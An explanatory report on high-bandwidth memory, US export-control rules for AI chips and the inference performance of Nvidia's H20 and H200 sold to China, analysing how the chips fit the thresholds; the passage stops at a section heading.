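# Nvidia's licensed China chips as a legal source of high-bandwidth memory

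## High-bandwidth memory, AI chips and export licences

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked vertically and mounted beside a processor. It delivers data far faster than ordinary memory, and every major maker of AI chips uses it. The United States has barred the sale of HBM to China since December 2024. With interruptions, however, it has let Nvidia, the American company that leads the AI chip market, sell China finished processors that contain large amounts of HBM. The first was the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200.

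Nvidia has stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China, at least for now. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts this on 17 November 2026 and gave no reason. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H20 and H200; Blackwell and Rubin are newer. The US permission was still in place that week, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

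### The memory and the processor

The two main parts of an AI chip are a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and the memory that supplies its data. In an ordinary computer, the working memory, called DRAM (dynamic random access memory), sits on separate chips and sends data to the processor across the circuit board through fairly narrow channels. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also uses DRAM but arranges it differently. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), the manufacturer stacks several DRAM dies and connects them with tiny vertical links called through-silicon vias. A small logic die at the bottom of the stack handles data traffic with the processor. The stack and processor sit side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring.

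High-bandwidth memory moves data faster than ordinary memory because it uses more wires. An ordinary memory module in a personal computer has 64 data lines. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, lists a memory interface 8,192 bits wide for its MI325X chip, with up to 6 billion transfers a second on each line. At eight bits to the byte, that is about 6.1 trillion bytes a second, which AMD rounds to 6 terabytes per second.

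Memory capacity is how much data a chip's memory holds, in gigabytes (GB). Memory bandwidth is how much data moves between the memory and the processor each second, in gigabytes or terabytes per second (GB/s or TB/s). AI Frontiers compares HBM to a factory's stockroom and conveyor belt. Capacity is like the size of the stockroom, and bandwidth is like the speed of the belt.

A chip can have high memory capacity but low bandwidth, or the reverse. The Chinese company Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950PR AI chips both have 128 GB of memory. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, the 910C has twice the bandwidth because Huawei probably built the 950PR with a cheaper memory that is not HBM.

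People in the industry use "chip" to mean either a single piece of silicon or the complete packaged device. Customers buy the packaged device, so when Nvidia sells an H200, the HBM goes with it. Lawyers call memory sold this way co-packaged.

### Training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. To train a model, computers repeatedly run enormous amounts of text or other data through it, measure its errors and adjust the weights. Developers train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of chips at once, so the links between chips matter as well as the chips themselves.

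Inference means running a trained model to produce answers, as when a chatbot replies to a question. It has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and in decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Prefill depends mostly on the chip's arithmetic speed, while decode depends much more on memory bandwidth.

### Export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and applies export controls, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations cover American goods and some goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so BIS can stop a South Korean company from selling memory to China.

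An export licence is the government's permission to sell stated goods to a stated buyer. The exporter applies, and BIS decides together with other agencies. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on its merits against set conditions. BIS can still license a sale under a presumption of denial or refuse one after a case-by-case review.

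The change of policy still matters, partly because it affects whether companies apply. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. In the rule that made the change, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. To qualify for case-by-case review, an applicant must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay orders from American customers and that the chips are not for military use. If the applicant neither provides that certification nor commits to provide it before export, BIS presumes denial.

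### How the rules measure a chip

BIS also has to decide which processors are powerful enough to control at all. Since its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it has relied on two measures. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because these are two steps. Chipmakers' datasheets normally count both, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers.

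There is one trap in reading the datasheets. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H200, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Without sparsity the speed is half as high:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The formula includes bit length because a chip processes short numbers faster than long ones. The H200 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and 1,979 × 8 again gives 15,832. A company therefore cannot change its chip's score by quoting a different number format.

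The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

Performance density is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of its logic silicon. For the H200, which has a die of 814 square millimetres, it is about 19.4. BIS introduced this measure because, under a TPP limit alone, a buyer could easily get around the rules by ordering many small chips, each under the limit, with the same total computing power.

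Neither formula includes memory, so a designer can cut a processor's arithmetic performance until both numbers are low without reducing its HBM, which is roughly what Nvidia did with the H20. BIS set a memory test for finished processors in its January 2026 rule, which allows case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" (the memory bandwidth of the whole processor) under 6,500 GB/s.

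### The chips in question

Five processors come up again and again in the argument over these sales.

| Chip | Memory type | Capacity | Bandwidth | TPP | Status for sale to China, as last reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | HBM3 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 15,832 | Within both January 2026 limits; the rule does not name it |
| Nvidia H20 | HBM3 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2,368 | US allows sales to vetted Chinese firms; Nvidia no longer ships it (November 2026) |
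| Nvidia H200 | HBM3E | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 15,832 | Case-by-case review; Nvidia no longer ships it (November 2026) |
| AMD MI308 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | AMD holds some licences (November 2025) |
| AMD MI325X | HBM3E | 256 GB | 6.0 TB/s | 20,918 | Case-by-case review; the rule names it as an example |

HBM3 and HBM3E are successive generations of high-bandwidth memory. The figures for the H100, H200 and MI325X come from the makers' specifications, with TPP calculated as above. The H20 is harder to document, so the table uses the numbers that analysts and resellers commonly quote. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, user 12150073 could not find an official datasheet, and a reply suggested asking the sales team.

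The MI308 is a version of AMD's MI300 that the company cut down to fit under US thresholds. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in November 2025 that the company had received some licences for it, but Wccftech's *AMD “Surprisingly” Receives Export Licenses for China-Specific Instinct MI308 AI Chips* described its specifications as not yet confirmed.

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because Nvidia kept the processor and changed the memory, adding 61 GB of capacity and about 43% more bandwidth. The H20 ranks far below both on TPP, with less than a sixth of the H100's computing power, but it has more memory capacity and bandwidth than the H100.

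In its January 2026 rule, BIS limited case-by-case review to chips that were on sale in the United States, and it capped the computing power a company may ship to China at half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same product. The H20 and MI308, which were made only for China, seem to fail both conditions. If so, applications to export them formally still face a presumption of denial, and their licences are exceptions to it.

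### China's shortage of HBM

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States together make 97% of the world's HBM, according to AI Frontiers. China's leading memory maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), was still producing second-generation HBM in early 2026, comparable to what South Korean firms first made in 2016. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule BIS published that December, ended China's legal direct purchases from the three leaders. Chinese firms had stockpiled foreign HBM in anticipation. Epoch AI estimates that they built up more than 10 million stacks before the controls took effect, and expects the stockpile to run out during 2026.

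The shortage limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, close to the number the Wall Street Journal has reported Huawei expects to ship. Only about 240,000 would use Chinese-made HBM. Another 430,000 would use the stockpile and HBM smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 would use newly smuggled HBM. The remaining 750,000 would be 950PRs, which don't use HBM. Huawei intends that chip for prefill, where low bandwidth matters least, and saves its scarce HBM for a sister chip, the 950DT. With enough HBM, Huawei would have had much less reason to split its product line this way.

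Epoch AI also separates Huawei's memory shortage from its other weaknesses. Counting only Chinese-made HBM on Huawei's side, it estimates that Nvidia could have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026, and that Nvidia's chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia nearly 200 times Huawei's computing output, mostly because of the difference in memory supply. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's memory advantage to fall to 11 times by 2028 as CXMT expands, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times.

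These figures come from models and have wide margins of error, and some other estimates of Chinese HBM are higher. AI Frontiers guessed in February 2026 that domestic production could supply about 600,000 H100-class chips that year across all Chinese chipmakers, but called the number highly uncertain. Even that many would fall well short of Chinese demand.

HBM is the part that China's chip industry lacks most in 2026, and a licensed Nvidia processor contains a lot of it. One H200 carries almost 50% more HBM than the 96 GB version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship this year. The buyer cannot easily move that memory to a Huawei chip, so the sale does not supply Huawei's factories as a shipment of loose HBM stacks would. But the buyer can use it to run AI models immediately, and for a company that wants to serve a chatbot to millions of people, that may be all it needs the memory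 for.

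## How memory bandwidth sets the speed of inference

During decode, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token it writes. When a chip serves only a few users, this takes longer than the arithmetic, so a chip with fast memory and slow arithmetic, like the H20, can match the speed of a much more powerful one. When a chip serves many users at once or processes long prompts, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and the H20 falls behind.

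### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Suppose a user pastes in a 4,000-token document and asks for a summary. During prefill, the chip loads each block of weights once and applies it to all 4,000 tokens, so it does thousands of operations for each byte it loads. The memory keeps up easily, so computing power determines how long the user waits for the first word.

A language model uses attention to relate each token to the tokens before it. This requires two sets of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values. The chip stores them in memory, in the key-value (KV) cache, which avoids a lot of repeated computation at each step. Each user has a separate cache, which grows with each token in the conversation.

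How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a formula for its size:

KV cache per token = 2 × bytes per number × numbers per head × KV heads × layers

A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side. Meta's open model Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8 KV heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each per token. With 8-bit numbers (one byte each), the cache takes 163,840 bytes per token, so a conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up about 1.3 GB.

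Decode starts once the chip has processed the prompt. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip cannot generate them in parallel. For every token, it reads the weights and the user's whole KV cache, and it does very little arithmetic with each byte. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for inference, estimates that decode in Alibaba's Qwen3 model needs roughly 100 times as much data per operation as prefill.

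Chips' memory bandwidth has been growing more slowly than their computing speed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, by Google researchers Ma and Patterson (2026), reports that the 64-bit computing speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

### The two limits

Memory bandwidth sets one limit on the speed of decode for a single user:

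tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Computing power sets another:

tokens per second ≤ operations per second ÷ operations per token

In the roofline model, a chip's maximum speed on a task is the lower of two limits, one set by its arithmetic and the other by its memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, writes this as the smaller of P and B × I, where P is the chip's peak computing speed, B is its memory bandwidth and I is the number of operations the task does per byte. The two limits are equal when I is P divided by B, which at 8 bits is 74 operations per byte for the H20 and about 590 for the H100. A task that does fewer operations per byte leaves some of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle, as many tasks do on an H100.

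A model with 70 billion parameters (weights) stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. Generating one token uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, or about 140 billion operations in total.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| Bandwidth limit for one user | 57 tokens/s | 48 tokens/s | 69 tokens/s |
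| Compute limit for all users together | 2,114 tokens/s | 14,136 tokens/s | 14,136 tokens/s |
| Users needed to reach the compute limit | 37 | 295 | 206 |

When serving one user, the H20 is 19% faster than the H100, even though the H100 has almost seven times its computing power. The H20 uses under 3% of its computing power, and the H100 uses about a third of 1%.

Operators use the idle computing power by batching, in which the chip reads the weights once and uses them to write one token for each of many users. Ten users on an H20 still get 57 tokens a second each, 570 in total. At 37 users the H20 reaches its maximum of 2,114 tokens a second, so each additional user slows down the others. The H100 still has unused computing power at that point, and its total passes the H20's at about 44 users, when each user on either chip gets roughly 48 tokens a second. With 100 users, the H100 writes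 about 4,800 tokens a second, compared with the H20's 2,114. From 295 users on, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast, which is the full ratio of the two chips' computing power.

The bandwidth limit is a good guide to real speeds for small batches. *How To Scale Your Model* puts actual decode times within about 1.5 times the time needed to load the weights, unless batches are large or chips have to exchange a lot of data. In *MLSYSIM* (2026), a simulation of a single user running an 8-billion-parameter model, 10% more memory bandwidth cut the time per token by 8.8%, while 10% more computing power made no difference.

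### What the example leaves out

The example makes the H20 look worse relative to the H100 than it is, because it ignores KV cache reads. Batching does not help with these reads, because each user's cache serves only that user. The textbook's fuller formula includes the time to read every user's cache in each step. Under this formula, with 8,192-token conversations, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 51 users instead of 44. Longer conversations raise that number, and beyond about 50,000 tokens per user, the H20 stays ahead for any number of users.

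The H20 also benefits from having more memory than the H100. After loading 70 GB of weights, an H100 has 10 GB left, enough for 44 users to have conversations of only about 1,400 tokens each. With 8,192-token conversations, one H100 has room for 7 users, an H20 for 19 and an H200 for 52. Operators get around this limit by spreading the model over several chips and pooling their memory, but the chips then have to communicate.

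Communication adds a delay to every token. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) models the time per step as the longer of the computing time and the memory time, plus the time chips spend waiting for each other. This waiting time is much the same for an H20 as for an H100, so it shrinks the faster chip's relative lead. Communication between servers can be slower for the H20. The H20 servers that the Chinese company Ant Group describes have half the network capacity of servers with the H800, an earlier version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

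The largest omission is prefill, which is much slower on the H20 than on the H100. A 4,096-token prompt needs about 573 trillion operations on the example model. At peak speed, that takes 1.9 seconds on an H20 and 0.3 seconds on an H100.

Software overhead slows every chip. It matters most when each step is short, as in small batches, so it probably reduces the H20's lead there. Speculative decoding, a software technique, increases speed. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates that this can double the speed of a large model at no extra cost. The checking uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise go unused, and the H100 has much more of it than the H20.

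### Why published comparisons disagree

In November 2023, before mass production of the H20 began, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that the H20, one of Nvidia's new China chips, was more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. By contrast, Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20* reports that the H20 is 3.3 to 6.7 times slower than the H100 in AI workloads.

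Both can be roughly right, because they describe opposite ends of the worked example. The 20% figure is close to the H20's 19% advantage in bandwidth, which a user would notice in decode when the chip is serving few people. *Ban the H20*, by the policy analyst Somala, gives the H20 20% more peak tokens per second than the H100 and a 25% shorter wait between tokens "at low batch sizes". Bandwidth alone would shorten the wait by about 16%, so some of the reported gain must come from something else, perhaps the larger memory.

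Tom's Hardware's range comes from dividing the H100's peak computing speed by the H20's. It applies to prefill and training, and to decode with hundreds of users. The lower end of the range looks like a mistake, because Tom's Hardware lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 495 trillion operations per second, half the correct figure of about 989 trillion. With the correct figure, the H100's peak speed is 6.7 times the H20's at both 8 and 16 bits.

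The number of H20s a company needs to run a chatbot depends on how many users share each chip and how long their prompts are, so it can't be calculated from either figure.

### Measured speeds of the H20

Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, ran DeepSeek-R1 on servers with eight 96 GB H20s each (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Together with SGLang*). DeepSeek-R1 is an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and SGLang is open-source software for running models. The team used separate servers for prefill and decode, with one server in each prefill group and two in each decode group. With 4,096-token prompts, each prefill server processed 16,500 tokens a second and each decode server generated 5,700.

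The decode results vary with the number of users much as the worked example predicts. The table compares them with a test of the H100 by LMSYS, which hosts the SGLang project.

| Chip and set-up | Users per chip | Tokens/s per chip | Tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, 16 chips, DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 43 | 43 |
| H20, 16 chips, DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 423 | 35 |
| H20, 16 chips, DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 675 | 21 |
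| H20, 16 chips, DeepSeek-R1 | 48 | 714 | 15 |
| H100, 72 chips, DeepSeek-V3 | 128 | 2,172 | 17 |

Going from 32 to 48 users on an H20 produces only 6% more tokens, because the chip has nearly run out of arithmetic capacity and communication is slowing it as well. Speculative decoding runs into the same arithmetic limit. When Zhang and colleagues had the model guess further ahead, a lone user's speed rose from 43 to 52 tokens a second. With 32 users, the chip's total output fell from 675 to 554 tokens a second, because checking wrong guesses used arithmetic capacity the chip no longer had to spare.

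The H100 figures are for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same size and design as R1, and come from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, an eight-chip H100 server processed 50,300 prompt tokens a second in prefill and wrote 17,400 tokens a second in decode. Both rates are about three times the H20's, at a similar speed per user.

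This comparison is only approximate. LMSYS simulated the effect of speculative decoding on the H100, assuming that 70% of the guesses would be right, while Ant Group actually ran it. The H100 test also spread decode over nine servers instead of two, and the two teams tuned their software differently. However, DeepSeek's own service was also faster than Ant Group's H20s. It wrote 14,800 tokens a second per server of eight H800s, 2.6 times Ant Group's result for the H20. The H800 has the same computing power and memory bandwidth as the H100.

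The gap of about three is well below the 6.7 that computing power alone would give. In decode, the chips still have to read the KV caches, which the H20 does faster. In prefill, LMSYS found that some H100s sat idle while others handled the busiest parts of the model, so some of their extra computing power went unused.

LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes a more recent test with a much larger model, of 1.6 trillion parameters. It used a version of the H20 with 141 GB of memory, as much as the H200 has. Eight of these chips generated up to 271 tokens a second for one user. The published figure for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, is 384 tokens a second. The B300 was 1.42 times as fast, with about 46 times the computing power in the number formats each chip used but only 1.67 times the bandwidth. Its bandwidth is 8 TB/s, so this H20 must have about 4.8 TB/s,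 the same as the H200.

Speculative decoding accounts for much of the H20's speed in that test. In a set-up with two servers, a single user got 38 tokens a second without it and 150 to 174 with it. The set-up behind the one-server record is also impractical for a service, because with a million-token prompt the server had room for only one user. In a more realistic set-up, with 16 chips serving 16 users each, an eight-chip server generated 4,670 tokens a second, or about 36 per user. Over the course of the project, better software raised the output of each H20 serving 32 users with 4,000-token prompts from 320 to 703 tokens a second.

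### Measured speeds of the H200

The H200 and H100 have the same processor, so comparing them shows the effect of the H200's extra memory. SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark that measures how many tokens a second a chip handles at a set speed per user. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200* uses 8,000-token prompts, 1,000-token answers and 8-bit weights. At 38 tokens a second per user, the H100 handled 1,848 tokens a second and the H200 handled 3,310, or 79% more. At 58 tokens a second per user, the H200's lead grew to 115%.

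These gains are well above the 43% increase in bandwidth. Memory capacity probably accounts for most of the rest. After loading a 70 GB model, the H200 has seven times as much memory left as the H100, so it can hold many more long conversations at once.

The H200's extra memory helps less with short prompts and very large batches. In a 2024 round of the industry benchmark MLPerf, Nvidia ran the older Llama 2 70B on the H100 and the H200, and at equal power the H200 was up to 28% faster. Nvidia said the H200 was now limited by arithmetic rather than memory. After another year of software work, Nvidia's *Speed Demon* reported that the H100 had reached 1.5 times its original result and the H200 1.6 times the H100's original result. On those rounded figures, the additional memory made the H200 about 7% faster.

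In the DeepSeek-R1 benchmark, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 tokens a second per chip at 50 tokens a second per user, counting both prompt and generated tokens. Its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives 74. This 13-fold difference is far more than the hardware can explain. The best H200 results came from different serving software, and SemiAnalysis kept testing that chip until May 2026, three months after its last H100 run. When SemiAnalysis counts only total output, regardless of speed per user, the H200's best result is 2.2 times the H100's.

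Some of the difference is real, because R1's weights take up about 671 GB at 8 bits. They fit in the memory of eight H20s (768 GB) or eight H200s (1,128 GB), but not eight H100s (640 GB). The *expert parallel deployment* guide for vLLM, another open-source serving program, shows how to start a model of this size on a single server of H20s or H200s, and refers H100 owners to the directions for using several servers. Across many H200s, vLLM has reached about 2,200 tokens a second per chip on DeepSeek's models.

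### What changes the balance

**Mixture-of-experts models.** Most large open models now divide many of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, so a token needs only about half as many operations as in the 70-billion-parameter example, but the chips still have to hold all the weights. Batching also works less well, because DeepSeek's design sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, and each expert therefore handles only about one token in 32. Arithmetic becomes the limit on the H20 only when a group of chips processes roughly 1,200 tokens in each step, compared with 37 for the dense model. Ant Group's 16 chips came close to that with 32 users each, because speculative decoding had them process two tokens per user. Sparse models of this kind suit chips with large, fast memory. *FengHuang*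 adds that they push even some prefill work towards the memory limit.

A user with a 64,000-token conversation needs 15.75 GB of KV cache on Llama 3 405B, according to Davies and colleagues at Nvidia, so 32 such users need 504 GB. The team also calculated that serving 32 users takes about 42 operations per byte on Llama 3 405B and 90 on DeepSeek-V3. The H20's balance point is 74, so it would be short of bandwidth on the Llama model and slightly short of arithmetic on DeepSeek's. An H100, which balances at about 590, would be far short of bandwidth on both.

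Model designers have responded by shrinking the cache, which weakens the case for the H20. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores the keys and values in compressed form. Somala credits it with cutting the cache by more than 90%, and argues that this shifts the limit on short and medium-length tasks back towards compute, while bandwidth still limits the longest ones. Other developers now use full attention in only a few layers, and in the rest use kinds that need only a small, fixed-size memory. Combining the two methods reduced the cache about 36-fold on Ring-2.5-1T, a model with a trillion parameters.

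A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and all of that is decode. Ma and Patterson list memory capacity and bandwidth as the main hardware bottlenecks for reasoning models. Ant Group's H20s gave each of 32 users 21 tokens a second. At that speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about eight minutes. Processing a short question would take a second or two at most.

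**Reinforcement learning.** Developers train reasoning models partly by trial and error. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is ordinary inference, done one token at a time. The adjustment can process all the tokens of a finished attempt at once, as prefill does.

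Learning from a token takes about three times as many operations as writing it, but Somala estimates that chips use only about 10% of their peak computing speed when writing, compared with 30% to 50% when training. By this rough calculation, a chip spends 1 to 1.7 times as long writing an attempt as learning from it, and longer still if the developer discards some attempts. A developer could therefore use H20s to write the attempts and stronger chips to adjust the model. The H20's advantage is smaller here than in a chatbot because nobody is waiting for the output. The developer can therefore use very large batches, which are limited by computing speed rather than memory bandwidth.

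**Separate chips for prefill and decode.** A company that separates the two stages can run prefill on chips with more computing power and decode on chips with fast memory, instead of compromising on one chip for both. Using the H20 only for decode avoids its main weakness, which is limited computing power. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, tested this approach with Tsinghua University in *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026). They sent long prompts to a separate cluster of chips with more computing power, which returned the KV caches over an ordinary network. Compared with using one kind of chip throughout, the system handled 54% more work and cut the longest waits for a first token by 64%. At equal cost it handled only about 15% more work, so much of the 54% gain came from spending more on hardware.

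Splitting prefill and decode between data centres depends on small caches. With 32,000-token prompts, eight H200s running MiniMax-M2.5, which uses full attention throughout, produce cache data at about 60 gigabits a second, too much for most links between data centres. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which uses full attention in only a few layers, produces under 5. The transfer is much easier inside a single data centre, and LMSYS describes a service built entirely from H20s that does prefill on the 96 GB version and decode on the 141 GB one. Ma and Patterson note that the split also makes larger decode batches easier to run, and that larger batches make decode depend less on memory bandwidth.

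## How the rules let the H20 keep its memory

The H20 fell outside two American rules that might have stopped Nvidia from selling it in China. The October 2023 chip rule limited a processor's computing power but not its memory. The December 2024 memory rule restricted loose stacks of HBM but exempted HBM already mounted beside a processor. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 to most Chinese companies without a licence until April 2025, when the US government began requiring one.

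### The October 2023 thresholds

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022. The limits covered computing power and interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips. In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect measure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its China chips around that measure.

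According to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), the agency kept its 2022 threshold for computing power (TPP) and added one for performance density. It also considered whether the maker designs or markets the chip for data centres. For other chips, such as gaming cards, only a TPP of 4,800 or more counts.

The H20 is a data-centre chip, so all the thresholds applied to it. Analysts commonly put its speed at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and its die area at about 814 square millimetres, the same as the H200's.

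TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The table compares these scores with the thresholds in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule. A row applies to a chip only if the chip meets both conditions in that row.

| What the seller must do | TPP | Performance density | Why the H20 falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a licence | 4,800 or more | any | TPP is about half the threshold |
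| Get a licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Density is about half the threshold |
| Notify BIS | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | TPP is 32 too low |
| Notify BIS | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Density is 0.3 too low |

A TPP of 2,400 corresponds to 150 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the H20 does 148 trillion. Patel and colleagues, who published the H20's specifications in November 2023, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

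A slightly faster H20 would have crossed that line but would not have been banned, because BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing for chips in the two lower rows. The seller tells BIS about a planned sale to China, BIS and other agencies have 25 days to review it, and the seller can ship if they do not object. At 2,368, the H20 did not need this review.

The H20 seems to belong instead in an entry for lesser chips, which covers any processor that does at least 8 trillion operations a second. BIS called the goods in that entry "low-level items". The entry also has the one test that measures how fast data moves in and out of a chip, but it counts only traffic with chips "other than volatile memories". HBM is volatile memory, meaning it loses its contents when the power goes off, so the test does not cover the H20's main strength, its memory bandwidth.

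BIS said it set the 2023 thresholds to restrict chips that fell below the 2022 limits but that it had learned were nearly as good for training AI models as the chips already restricted. Computing power is a reasonable way to identify such chips, but it is a much worse guide to inference speed.

### What Nvidia cut and what it kept

The H20 is a cut-down H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China*. Nvidia probably had it ready so quickly because it started from a finished processor. BIS announced the new rule on 17 October 2023, and by 9 November Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia had samples of three new China chips, the H20, L20 and L2, and would begin mass production within a month. Only the H20 used CoWoS, the process by which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC mounts HBM beside a processor, so the other two presumably had no HBM.

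By one account, Nvidia disabled about 41% of the H100's cores to make the H20. That alone would have left the H20 with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 9,300, almost four times the 2,400 threshold. Its actual TPP is 15% of the H100's, so each remaining core must do the arithmetic that TPP measures at about a quarter of the H100's rate. Slowing the cores therefore reduced TPP more than disabling some of them did.

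Keeping the H100's large die also helped, because BIS designed its performance density measure to catch small, efficient chips. BIS counts the whole area of a logic die, including the parts that the maker has disabled, so cutting the H100's computing power by 85% cut its performance density by 85% too, from 19.4 to 2.9. On any die under 740 square millimetres, the H20's TPP of 2,368 would have given a density above 3.2, and Nvidia would have had to notify BIS.

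Nvidia gave the H20 20% more memory capacity and 19% more memory bandwidth than the H100. The H100's package has places for six stacks, but its 80 GB corresponds to five stacks of 16 GB, each supplying 670 GB/s. Six such stacks would provide 96 GB and about 4.0 TB/s. The H20 therefore appears to have a sixth active stack, which would explain the increases without faster memory.

The HBM3 almost certainly came from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, which the December 2024 rule stopped from selling the same kind of stack directly to Chinese chipmakers.

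Nvidia later upgraded the H20's memory. The 141 GB version that LMSYS tested in 2026 appears to have a bandwidth of about 4.8 TB/s. If it also uses six stacks, each supplies 800 GB/s, a fifth more than in the original. The 2023 rule would have allowed this upgrade, or a bigger one, without a licence.

### The December 2024 memory rule

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to cut off China's supply of imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China's own AI chips depended on. BIS reasoned that as processors get faster, they need more memory capacity and bandwidth, or part of their computing power goes to waste. It intended the rule to slow China's efforts to make its own advanced AI chips.

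The rule measures memory by its bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

Memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre needs a licence for export to China. BIS chose density over plain bandwidth for much the same reason it had added performance density a year earlier. If the limit were on bandwidth alone, a chipmaker could use more, smaller stacks, each under the limit, at little extra cost. The threshold is low enough to cover every HBM stack then in production but excludes the ordinary memory in consumer devices. It also applies to stacks that depart from the industry's HBM standards, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by changing the format.

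BIS presumes denial of licence applications for sales to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, and approval for sales to most foreign companies that operate there.

A narrow licence exception also covers older memory with a density below 3.3, but only sellers from the United States and allied countries can use it. The company that designs the finished chip must buy the stacks directly, and the seller must ship them straight to the site that will package them. The rule requires checks that the stacks end up in the intended chips. If the seller finds a discrepancy of more than 1% between the stacks it shipped and those in the chips that come back, it must explain the gap before shipping more or report it to BIS within 60 days. In most cases the finished chip must also stay below the 2023 thresholds for TPP and performance density, so even for loose memory, permission to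 export depends largely on the processor.

The exemption that mattered for the H20 is in a technical note, which excludes from the rule any HBM packaged with a logic chip "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". The rule still covers HBM attached to a logic chip that serves only as a control interface, because otherwise a supplier could add a simple interface chip to a stack and call the result a processor.

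### The same memory, sold two ways

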